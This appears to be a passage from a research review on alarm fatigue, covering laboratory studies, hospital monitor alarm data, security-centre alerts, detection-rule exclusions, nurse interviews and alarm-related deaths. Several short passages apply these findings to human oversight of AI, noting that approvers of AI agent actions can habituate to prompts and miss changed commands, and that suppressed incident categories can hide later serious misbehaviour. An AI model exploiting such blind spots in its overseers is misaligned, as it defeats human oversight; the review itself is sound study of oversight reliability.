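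How a watcher's standard drifts therefore seems to depend on what they learn after each decision as well as on how rare the danger is. A nurse who walks to the bedside soon finds out that an alarm was false, and people who get this kind of feedback become reluctant to judge something dangerous. An official who closes an AI incident report may never learn whether it was an early sign of something worse. If the results carry over from coloured dots, which is a large step, that official would either keep a steady standard or start to treat milder incidents as serious. Treating milder incidents as serious would send more trivial reports to whoever investigates them. People who approve an AI agent's actions get misleading feedback whenever a bad approval does no visible damage.

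The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planting known targets and giving feedback on them reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often people had practised on the same kind of target. Rehearsing familiar kinds of incident might therefore give overseers of AI little help with an unfamiliar one.

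### Repeated security warnings

Vance and colleagues looked for habituation to computer security warnings in brain activity and eye movements. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day for five days and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied, sometimes with a warning symbol or a red background and sometimes with an animation that made them jiggle or grow. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness.

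Activity in brain regions that process images fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also paused at fewer points on each warning, an average of 9.1 on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Both measures declined more slowly for the warnings that changed. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline during the week, and the recovery was no greater for the changing warnings. The eye movements suggested that the recovery shrank as the week went on, though the brain scans did not confirm this.

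A person who pays less attention to a warning may still obey it, because a glance can be enough to recognise it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field test on students' own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. More than a third of the lists contained a risky item, such as permission to charge purchases to the user's credit card or delete their photos, and the students had instructions to refuse those apps.

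The 102 students who took part long enough to be counted saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who had always seen the same warning design refused only 55%, while those who had seen a changing design refused 76%. The odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although this result was barely statistically significant.

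None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. But the apps were equally harmless in both groups, so harmlessness alone can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups, and habituation is the most likely cause. Learning to discount the warnings may still account for some of the 11-point fall among students who saw a changing design.

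Repetition can also keep people from noticing that a warning's text has changed. In a 2013 online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, Bravo-Lillo and others repeatedly showed people a message box in rapid succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. People may make the same mistake with approval prompts for AI agents, because the box stays the same while the command inside it changes.

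### Which explanation fits, and for whom

Discounting accounts for the experiments on reliability better than habituation does. Habituation predicts that people will respond less as they hear more alarms, but most of Bliss's participants adjusted their responses to the share of alarms that were true. Dixon's students with a perfect alarm heard five times as many alarms as those whose alarm was prone to misses, but they responded about as quickly, and every alarm in both groups was true. The app store result, however, favours habituation, because the two designs were equally accurate and differed only in appearance.

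None of these experiments gave people more alarms than they had time to answer, so overload remains largely untested. Dixon's results suggest that discounting alarms could contribute to overload. Students who distrusted their alarm system spent longer on each alarm and did worse at their other task, and a nurse who double-checked every alarm would have less time for other work.

The prevalence effect occurs even without alarms, so it is not strictly alarm fatigue. It most resembles discounting, because the watcher learns to expect that the next case will be harmless. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this learning may be unconscious, because delayed feedback disrupts unconscious learning and they found no reliable effect when feedback came only after a block of trials. However, all their evidence on delayed feedback came from one publication.

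The size of these effects among trained staff is less clear. Expertise does not seem to protect people from the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. There is no comparable evidence here on whether nurses or security analysts match probabilities or habituate as students do.

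Higher stakes would probably help, but perhaps not enough. Dixon's students earned $9 an hour plus bonuses, and a mistake led at worst to a red flash on the screen and a smaller bonus. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. The stakes in these experiments were far lower than the possible death of a patient, so the results can't show whether very high stakes would overcome the effect.

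Other features of laboratory experiments could make their results overstate or understate the problem. Researchers often give feedback after every item, which enlarges the prevalence effect, while many real searchers seldom learn what they missed. But most of the low-prevalence experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed put targets in 2% to 5% of cases. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, and rarer targets produce larger shifts. The longest of these tests of repeated warnings lasted only three weeks. Short tasks also leave out much of what staff can do about a bad alarm over months or years, such as asking a colleague to check it, getting someone to fix the rule, or switching it off.

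## Field measurements of alarms and responses in hospitals and security centres

Nurses on real wards work with far less reliable alarms than most laboratory volunteers do. The worst alarm in Dixon's experiment was right 56% of the time, whereas most of the alarms that Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) checked for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* were false. They recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each bed, about one every eight minutes.

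Four nurse researchers reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds by hand. They could see all seven electrical tracings, while the bedside nurse's screen showed two, and they could also check other signals. For example, if a patient's arterial pressure stayed normal during an alarm for asystole, meaning a stopped heart, the alarm was false. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, and when pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. The false share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, 67% for asystole, and 97% for one type of slow rhythm.

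A single patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. The patient's heart signal was weak in the limb leads but strong enough in the chest lead, much the same problem as in the death Pelter and Drew described. The overall result doesn't depend on this patient, because even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and 502 were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, three of them under do-not-resuscitate orders. About one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320 therefore signalled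 an emergency that staff might need to treat.

Some of the alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor raised more than 15,000 alarms for the irregular rhythm and another 15,000 for the rate, or about 211 an hour in total. A nurse could have changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message and raised the heart rate limit.

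### Why published shares differ so much

Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, reviewed 24 observational studies of hospital monitor alarms. The share of alarms that needed attention or treatment ranged from less than 1% to 36%. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers counted alarms, though monitors and patients also differed.

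The studies did not all count the same alarms. The review's figure of 0.3% for Drew's study is the 12 sustained episodes as a share of ventricular tachycardia alarms only. The 36% comes from a study of blood-oxygen alarms on one adult ward.

The share of alarms counted as unnecessary depends heavily on the definition used. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed the care of children in a Philadelphia hospital and judged whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. A valid alarm correctly described the child's condition. An actionable alarm was valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the general ward, the figures were 39% and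 1%. A researcher could therefore correctly report from the same intensive care recordings either that 24% of these alarms were false or that 87% needed no action.

The number of alarms also depends on how long a monitor waits before it sounds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented almost all of those.

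If base rates were the main influence, the share of useful alarms should be higher where patients are sicker. That holds for the children in Philadelphia, but the adults in Paine's review show the opposite pattern, with a share of 20% to 36% on general wards and less than 1% to 26% in intensive care. Differences in method probably outweigh the effect of the base rate. Paine and colleagues also found that often a single person had decided which alarms were actionable and nobody had checked that person's judgement. Only four of the 24 studies met their standard for a lower risk of bias. It is safe to say that most hospital monitor alarms need no action, but an exact percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined an actionable alarm.

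### How quickly nurses respond

By 2015, few studies had tested whether exposure to useless alarms makes nurses respond worse. Paine and colleagues found only two that related the number of alarms to response times.

One of the two, by Voepel-Lewis and others, looked at oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and 42 to 45 seconds to respond to the rest. The difference was barely statistically significant. The number of false alarms had no detectable relation to response time, which counts against the idea that nurses slow down because they have learned to distrust the monitor.

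The other was the Philadelphia study. Bonafide's group filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in a child's room for as long as six hours. They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician inside. They compared that time with the number of nonactionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

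| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until nurses had answered three-quarters | Response time in the statistical model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
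| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

In the model, response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest and highest exposure. In the raw ward data, nurses answered half of the alarms in the most exposed group within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the least exposed group. The slower responses took longer, however, and nurses needed almost an hour to answer three-quarters of the alarms. The most exposed group contained only 58 alarms, perhaps from a handful of children, so one difficult afternoon could explain much of the increase.

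Bonafide and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with alarm fatigue. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. They had also deliberately approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates. The cameras may have made the nurses respond faster, as four of the 36 said, but that alone would not explain why response times rose with exposure.

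A larger 2017 study by Bonafide's group looked at what else predicts how quickly nurses respond. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the researchers analysed 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses in one unit. Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were also faster if they had only one patient, had worked for less than a year, or had already responded to an alarm from the same child. Responses were also faster if the child was on the service for complex cases or had no family in the room. Nurses slowed a little with each hour of the shift.

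Several of these findings fit more than one explanation for alarm fatigue. Nurses with a single patient have more time, so their faster responses suggest that overload slows the others. The hourly slowing could be habituation to the day's alarms or ordinary tiredness. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists physical and mental fatigue among the influences on response. New nurses may respond quickly because they have not yet learned to discount alarms, or because they cannot tell which ones can wait.

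The study's most important finding is that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for all alarms. The hospital inferred in its summary that they were "highly skilled at predicting which alarms were going to be important". If so, the seven-minute average mostly reflects nurses sensibly neglecting unimportant alarms, and researchers who measure response to all alarms together will mistake good judgement for fatigue.

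This result may be partly circular, because a nurse who arrives within a minute is more likely to find something that still needs treatment, and treatment is one of the things that makes an alarm count as actionable. The 2015 definition reduced this risk by including alarms that should have led to action. Actionable alarms are also rare (only 1% on the ward in 2015), so the average response time is based on few events, and an average of under a minute could still include an occasional emergency that nobody answered for half an hour.

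In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) found similar selectivity in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. Each baby has a private room, so nurses often cannot see the patient when an alarm reaches their handheld device. A camera on the monitor photographed the door every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours, ten premature infants set off 5,967 critical alarms, the monitors' highest category. A nurse was typically already in the room for about a third of them. For the others, a nurse came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

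The odds that a nurse responded were about 1.5 times as high for a slow heart rate alarm as for a low oxygen alarm. For ventilator alarms, which warned of problems such as a disconnected tube, they were about a third as high as for low oxygen. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Differences between the infants accounted for 30% of the variation in response. Nurses responded less often to infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen levels dip frequently, and more often to those with acute conditions such as sepsis or bleeding in the brain.

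The 26% response rate for "critical" alarms doesn't mean that nurses ignored the other 74%. In a questionnaire, they reported that they looked at the handheld device at once and often checked the tracings at a central post or on a screen in another room before deciding whether to go. The camera could not record these checks. Half of the low-oxygen alarms also lasted ten seconds or less, so many would have ended before a nurse could walk down the corridor. The nurses did not generally feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, but they worried about alarms that came while they were busy with another baby, because they could not tell whether a colleague was responding.

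Joshi and colleagues did not relate response speed to the number of recent alarms, so their results cannot show that exposure made nurses slower. They also treated an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came within 90 seconds, so an emergency that everyone missed would count as irrelevant. Many of the Dutch nurses reported responding faster when parents were in the room, but video from the Philadelphia hospital showed faster responses when families were absent. One possible reason for the Philadelphia result is that a parent can call for help, which makes it safer for a nurse to wait.

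### Severity levels and the confirmation button

Nurses in both hospitals worked out for themselves which alarms deserved attention, but monitors can do part of this ranking. For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues extracted 396,011 alarms, recorded in October and November 2023, from the central server of three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were technical alarms, usually for a faulty sensor signal. The rest concerned the patient and had two levels, each with its own beep. Level 1 covered severe problems, such as asystole or very low oxygen, and level 2 covered milder ones, such as a heart rate between 110 and 130.

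Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a level 1 alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a level 2 alarm. A quarter of level 2 confirmations took almost 15 minutes or longer, compared with 33 seconds or longer for level 1. Confirmation slowed as the total number of alarms rose, especially for level 2. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for level 1, while only about five extra added a second for level 2.

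At the busiest time of day, the departments had about 250 more technical alarms an hour than at five in the morning. On these estimates, an increase of that size would delay a typical level 1 confirmation by about two seconds (18%) and a level 2 confirmation by about 52 seconds (39%). The percentages are closer than the delays in seconds because level 1 times start so low. The level 1 estimate is imprecise, and the true delay could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a second to nearly four seconds, but even four seconds would rarely matter to a patient.

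This appears to be the best field evidence that staff can respond quickly to serious alarms despite many trivial ones, provided they can tell them apart by ear. It fits the idea that triage makes overload less dangerous. But some of the gap between 11 and 132 seconds must come from how the monitors handled the two levels, and the data can't show how much. Staff had to confirm a level 1 alarm by hand at the bedside. A level 2 alarm went silent by itself if the patient's readings returned to normal, although it stayed on the system until someone confirmed it. Staff therefore had good reason to confirm a level 1 alarm quickly to stop the noise, but little reason to hurry once a level 2 alarm had gone silent.

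Johansson and colleagues could not determine from the alarm logs which alarms were true, what staff did after confirming them, or even whether anyone looked at the patient. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers observed intensive care nurses and counted a response as ineffective if the nurse delayed, ignored the alarm, or silenced or deactivated it without investigating its cause. By that standard, 61% of responses were ineffective before the nurses had any special training. A log would still show a fast response if a nurse silenced an alarm immediately without investigating it.

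Researchers who rely on alarm logs could also make the opposite mistake and count a correct, prompt action as no response. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of the milder oxygen alarms in its archived data resolved without anyone silencing them. The archive alone did not show whether each baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had repositioned the baby or increased the oxygen.

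A severity level is also only as reliable as the detector that assigns it. Asystole and ventricular tachycardia belong to the top level in Sweden, but in San Francisco 67% of the asystole alarms and 87% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms were false. The Dutch nurses in effect overruled their monitors when they gave low priority to ventilator alarms in the "critical" category. People who sort AI incident reports have no patient to check a severity rating against, and a quick response to the highest category won't help with a serious incident wrongly given a lower rating.

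### Alarms in a security centre

Security centres have lower rates of true alarms than hospitals. Yang and colleagues measured the alarms at one working centre in a 2024 study. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, of which about 0.01%, or roughly two to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. At ten minutes per alarm, checking all the alarms from the quietest day would take 4,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 500 analysts.

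Another 27% of the alarms came from attempted attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers with a legitimate business explanation. So at most about a quarter of the alarms were false in the strict sense that nothing the rule describes had happened. Analysts who speak of "99% false positives", as some did to Alahmadi and colleagues, must be counting benign triggers, and perhaps failed attacks, as false.

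A more accurate sensor can remove the false asystole alarms, but it won't remove benign triggers, because the software has already identified those events correctly. The software doesn't have the information that the event is harmless in this context, so a person has to supply it, either for each alarm or once for all future alarms of the same kind.

### Suppression rules that stay in force

A suppression rule is a standing instruction that stops a detector from raising alarms in a named circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how such instructions build up in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Each rule describes a pattern in a single log record. Its maintainers can add an exclusion, which changes the rule's logic to:

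raise an alarm if the record matches the pattern **and not** the exclusion.

One rule, for instance, detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows computers, which an intruder might do to disable protective software. But upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program also delete and then restore those tasks, so every upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion to stop these alarms, with a comment explaining why.

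An exclusion is usually the sensible choice because it takes little effort and keeps the rest of the rule working. The maintainers of a public rule can't stop companies from upgrading their software. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of effort and may be impossible if the log lacks the information needed to tell the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the rule's severity leaves just as many alarms, and deleting the rule removes all of its protection.

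To see how these decisions change over time, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program to compare successive versions of each rule from December 2016 to April 2026, covering 8,234 revisions that changed what a rule matched. The program counted an exclusion as added if the rule's list of excluded circumstances grew while its coverage did not. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 wider. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

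The researchers also estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, using a method that accounts for exclusions too recent to have been followed that long. When maintainers removed an exclusion, they did so within a year in 76% of cases, and almost never after about two years.

Maintainers did not appear to revisit exclusions sooner when no other rule would catch the threat. They label the rules with the attack techniques each is meant to detect, and 84 of 329 techniques had only one rule in the collection. By the end of the study, 63 of 71 exclusions on these sole rules were still in force (89%), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on rules with some backup (86%). With only 71 cases, the comparison could miss a moderate difference, and the maintainers' labels are sometimes wrong.

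The history of one rule shows how this happens without anyone being careless. The rule detects programs that load a Windows component for making backup copies of files. Backup software does this legitimately, but ransomware also does it shortly before encrypting a victim's files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions over the years. Of these, 24 remain, and the other three were replaced with reworded versions. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded whole folders of programs and left a comment asking each organisation to replace one of these broad exclusions with a list of the programs it used. Three and a half years later, that exclusion was still unchanged in the public rule.

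Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose that exclusions last because they remove the alarms that would prompt analysts to reconsider them. The rule still fires for everything else, so it appears to be working. The early removals fit this account, since people are most likely to correct a decision while they still remember making it. It remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not ask any maintainers why they had left an exclusion in place.

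Their measurements have some weaknesses. One of the two researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the detected additions that could be judged, but more than a fifth of the whole sample was too ambiguous to classify. Removals may be rarer than the figures suggest, because the program counted some rewordings as removals. More importantly, SigmaHQ is not a working security centre. Its maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations, and a company that uses the rules may change them again and may inherit exclusions for software it has never owned.

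A lasting exclusion may also still be justified. If the antivirus program still deletes and restores its tasks, the reason for that exclusion is as good as it was in 2022. An exclusion that removes only harmless events improves the detector, because it lowers the false alarm rate without causing any missed attacks. It does harm only if a real attack falls within the excluded circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attacks, so they cannot say how often that has happened.

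Even so, the study describes a way for a warning system to become less sensitive that the usual accounts of tired staff would not predict, because the desensitisation is in the rule rather than in the staff. Every analyst in a centre may be rested, attentive and willing to investigate anything on the screen, but if an earlier colleague excluded the relevant circumstance, the serious signal produces no alarm for them to investigate. The nurse and doctor who silenced their patient's telemetry did something similar for one night and one patient, but an exclusion in a shared rule can apply for years in thousands of places, long after the people who judged it reasonable have left.

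The usual remedies, such as redesigning the alarm, adding staff or giving them rest, would not help, because the exclusion would still stop the alarm from being raised. Somebody has to review the rules, and the researchers suggest giving each exclusion an expiry date so that keeping it requires a decision. The same problem could affect those who sort AI incident reports. An office that received hundreds of reports of one harmless kind of AI misbehaviour might reasonably tell developers to stop sending them. If a later and more capable system did the same thing with worse consequences, the office would not receive a report.

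### What logs and video can show about cause

Logs are good for counting alarms because they cover every one for weeks or years, and staff seldom change their behaviour in response to being logged. Video also shows who came and when. Neither records what staff knew or why they stayed away, so the central finding, that nurses respond more slowly after many useless alarms, is hard to interpret.

The number of alarms could predict a slow response without causing it. The children with 80 or more nonactionable alarms in two hours may have differed in other ways from those with fewer than 30. Some may have been restless toddlers who kept pulling off their sensors, and a nurse who had just seen one of them playing would be right not to hurry. Others may have been very ill, and their nurses may have been busy arranging treatment. Delays could also cause alarms. If a nurse is stuck with another patient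 for an hour, alarms accumulate in the first room because no one is there to deal with their cause, and the nurse is late for the next one as well.

Bonafide's group also counted only alarms from the same patient, which makes it hard to distinguish habituation from discounting. Habituation to the sound should have slowed nurses' responses to all their patients, whereas learning that one child's monitor was unreliable should have slowed responses only to that child. Filming a nurse with two patients, one with many alarms and one with few, could separate these possibilities, but the researchers filmed two patients of the same nurse at once in only three sessions. The fast response to actionable alarms in 2017 favours well-informed discounting, since a nurse who had stopped noticing alarms would be slow to respond to the important ones too.

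The Swedish data have a related problem, because alarms are most frequent when the department is full and everyone is busy. Johansson and colleagues report that staffing rose and fell with the alarms, but they did not measure how many alarms each nurse heard. Slower confirmation at busy times is consistent with overload, but the alarms may contribute little to it compared with the work of caring for patients.

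Field records also have a limit that better study design would not remove. A security centre's log contains only the alarms its rules raised, so it omits any attack that an exclusion hid. Investigators can find such a miss only by starting from a known intrusion and working backwards to the alarm that should have sounded.

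## Interviews, surveys and accident reports

To learn why a nurse stayed away from a patient's room, researchers have to ask the nurse or read what investigators wrote after a patient died.

### How nurses describe it

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive care nurses at three teaching hospitals in southwest China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. Some described something like habituation, including a nurse with eight years' experience who compared it to building up a tolerance, so that "your threshold for alarms increases". Another nurse's account sounds more like discounting. After enough repetitions, the nurse said, "you start to think it's false" and respond more slowly. A nurse with a leadership role blamed overload, saying that "one pair of hands cannot handle so many tasks".

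Zhu and colleagues conclude that overload is the immediate trigger of alarm fatigue. However, they chose theories about mental load and job demands before they began, and sorted the nurses' remarks under them. The remarks support habituation and discounting about as well as they support overload.

The nurses also described what they do about alarms they consider unimportant. Some finish their current task first. Others let the alarm sound if a reading is slightly outside the normal range and the patient seems well. A first-year nurse said that if a patient had been there for days and the same alarm kept sounding, she would silence it without checking. But she also recalled a patient from the week before whose alarms had mostly been false, and whose blood pressure then really did drop. She thought the patient could have died if she had muted the monitor.

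Another nurse's colleague had silenced a patient's blood pressure alarm and had her back turned when the pressure fell. Staff resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully.

Nurses in these interviews attributed much of the worst behaviour to colleagues, who they said had turned off blood pressure monitoring to stop the alarms or ignored a device sounding right in front of them. A few nurses admitted to lapses of their own, but people tend to be more candid about their co-workers, so the interviews can't show how common the behaviour is.

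The interviews show that nurses can miss alarms for reasons other than fatigue. Experienced nurses said that newcomers sometimes fail to notice an alarm beside them because they are concentrating on something else and have not learned what the sound means. Other newcomers stop what they are doing for every alarm, which would fit the faster responses of first-year nurses in the Philadelphia videos. Several nurses thought they had become more sensitive to alarms with experience.

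Colleagues also give a tired nurse some protection. One interviewee said the most urgent alarms are so piercing that other nurses come to check when nobody seems to be responding. Someone approving an AI agent's actions alone at a desk doesn't have that backup.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined eleven interview studies from six countries. One nurse in these studies had a patient whose monitor gave false low-oxygen alarms for several days. When the alarm sounded again, the nurse assumed it was false, carried on working and sent off a blood sample. The patient had turned blue from lack of oxygen by the time the nurse went to look. This is a clear account of discounting, since the nurse heard the alarm and had a specific reason to disbelieve it.

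The synthesis is less useful for judging how often this happens, because Xu and colleagues included only studies of nurses who had experienced alarm fatigue. Their total of 249 nurses may also be too high. Two of the eleven studies have the same first author, and each reports the same four themes from telephone interviews with 27 American nurses. If both used the same interviews, the true total is 222.

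### What "99% false positives" means

A lead analyst at a British firm that monitors other organisations' networks said that 99% of its alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". The study by Alahmadi and colleagues takes its title from this remark, which was one person's impression rather than a count. After interviewing 21 people at seven security centres, the researchers concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

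To tell a benign trigger from a real attack, an analyst often needs to know about the business as well as the network.

One security operations centre, for example, noticed a flood of the messages that computers use to test network connections. The networking team, who sat at the next desks, could not explain it. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts. Analysts elsewhere investigated heavy traffic from their customer to another company until they discovered that the customer had recently bought that company. Analysts who work for outside firms may never get this kind of information, because customers limit what they share and some network diagrams are classified.

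Customers don't always distinguish benign triggers from false alarms. According to one engineer, a customer who already knows about an activity will call the alarm a false positive.

Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 analysts. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed, while twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. Analysts' estimates of how many alerts were legitimate included 1 in 100 and 50 in 200. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and others found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Differences in terminology may partly explain this conflict, since an analyst who uses "false positive" only for faulty detections will count far fewer of them.

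The interviews suggest that analysts discount alarms by source. They had little respect for tools that gave no reason for an alarm. They had more respect for rules that their own team had written to combine evidence from several tools. Discounting by source would explain this difference, although the team's rules may also have fired less often.

Incentives are part of the problem. Analysts at outside firms said they passed doubtful alarms on to customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the analyst but gives the customer more alarms to dismiss. A company that faces penalties for failing to report an AI incident would have a similar reason to report everything to regulators.

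These views come from a small group, mostly based in Britain, whom the researchers reached through senior managers. They are good evidence of how analysts reason, but weak evidence of how many alarms are false across the industry.

### Figures from the security industry

Larger surveys are hard to combine because they measure such different things. Arctic Wolf, which monitors networks for more than 10,000 customers, found that 71% of its alerts were false alarms, according to SC Media. BetaNews' *25 percent of security analysts' time is wasted on false positives* describes research by the Ponemon Institute. Rapid7 quotes a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 73% of organisations named false positives as their top detection challenge. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* quotes another SANS survey, run with the software company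 Anvilogic, in which practitioners attributed 66% of false positives to rules supplied by vendors.

These percentages describe different things, so they can all be true at once. The 71% is a share of alarms, the 25% is a share of working time, the 73% is an opinion about priorities, and the 66% is a claim about where false positives come from. Even 99% and 25% are compatible if analysts dismiss most false alarms in a few seconds.

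The figures that do measure roughly the same thing differ by a factor of almost 3,000. Arctic Wolf's number implies that up to 29% of alarms were genuine, while about 0.01% corresponded to true attacks at the centre that Yang and colleagues measured. Arctic Wolf may have counted alarms after more filtering, or counted harmless but unexplained events as genuine. Without knowing this, nobody can use either figure to predict the share of genuine alarms at another centre.

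Most of the publishers also sell a remedy. Exabeam, whose website carried the full Ponemon report, makes software for collecting and analysing security alarms. The Ponemon Institute's founder praised that software by name when he announced the results. Arctic Wolf used the same data to advertise that its own AI had filtered out 10% of its alerts. Rapid7 and Vectra AI sell detection tools too. Such companies have little reason to publicise a survey in which analysts say they are coping well, though this doesn't make the published numbers false.

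A worse problem is that none of these numbers counts ignored alarms. An analyst who investigates a false alarm wastes time but hasn't ignored the alarm. The most useful figure would be the share of real attacks whose alarms analysts saw and dismissed. A survey can't measure this, because respondents don't know which of the alarms they dismissed were real attacks.

### Deaths linked to hospital alarms

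Writers on alarm fatigue often cite 566 deaths. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, attribute the number to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but give no years. *Patient Deaths From ‘Alarm Fatigue’ a Nationwide Challenge*, a Becker's ASC Review article that relies on ABC News, dates the deaths to 2005 through 2008 and calls them "alarm-related". Its headline attributes them to alarm fatigue, which is a much stronger claim.

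The FDA collects reports of harm involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. A report that a device was involved in a death does not prove that the device or its user caused it. An "alarm-related" death could be one in which the alarm broke, was too quiet, was switched off, or sounded while nobody came. The 566 therefore counts reported deaths in which an alarm played some part, and readers can't tell from it how many involved fatigue. The count is also incomplete, because many incidents are never reported.

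Other counts from the same database are lower. Kowalczyk (2011), a reporter at The Boston Globe, found just over 200 deaths linked to alarms on patient monitors between January 2005 and June 2010. She told the Association of Health Care Journalists that the research organisation ECRI helped with the search. *Ventilator Errors Associated With 119 Nationwide Deaths From 2005-2011*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the Globe later linked another 119 deaths to ventilator alarms from 2005 to May 2011. Together the two counts come to about 335 deaths, over a longer period than the count of 566 covers. The total evidently depends on which devices and reports a researcher includes. Kowalczyk told CBS News that exact data were hard to find.

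Alarm fatigue accounts for a minority of the deaths that have been sorted by cause. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes how analysts in Pennsylvania searched the state's reports from June 2004 to December 2010 for deaths involving alarms and monitors. Of the 187 reports they found, 35 concerned the management of alarms, and the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a nurses' union, states that nine of those involved alarm fatigue. In 27 of the 119 ventilator cases, staff could not hear or respond to the alarm in time, but some of those nurses must simply have been out of earshot.

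In some of the deaths, staff had no audible alarm to respond to. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* describes a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital whose heart alarm was off. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Alarms on bedside physiological monitors* (2009) describes several cases in which alarms were off or inaudible. In one, the central monitoring station at a hospital for US veterans failed during a midnight shift, and when a patient's heart stopped, nobody outside the room could hear the bedside alarm.

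Excessive alarms can be the underlying cause when nobody hears an alarm. The Massachusetts union notes that nurses often turned the volume down to spare themselves and their patients the noise. If a patient dies because an alarm was too quiet to hear, the death is a result of earlier useless alarms, even if every nurse on the ward would have responded to a louder one. The national counts don't separate these deaths from ones that useless alarms didn't cause, such as those that occur after somebody forgets to switch an alarm back on.

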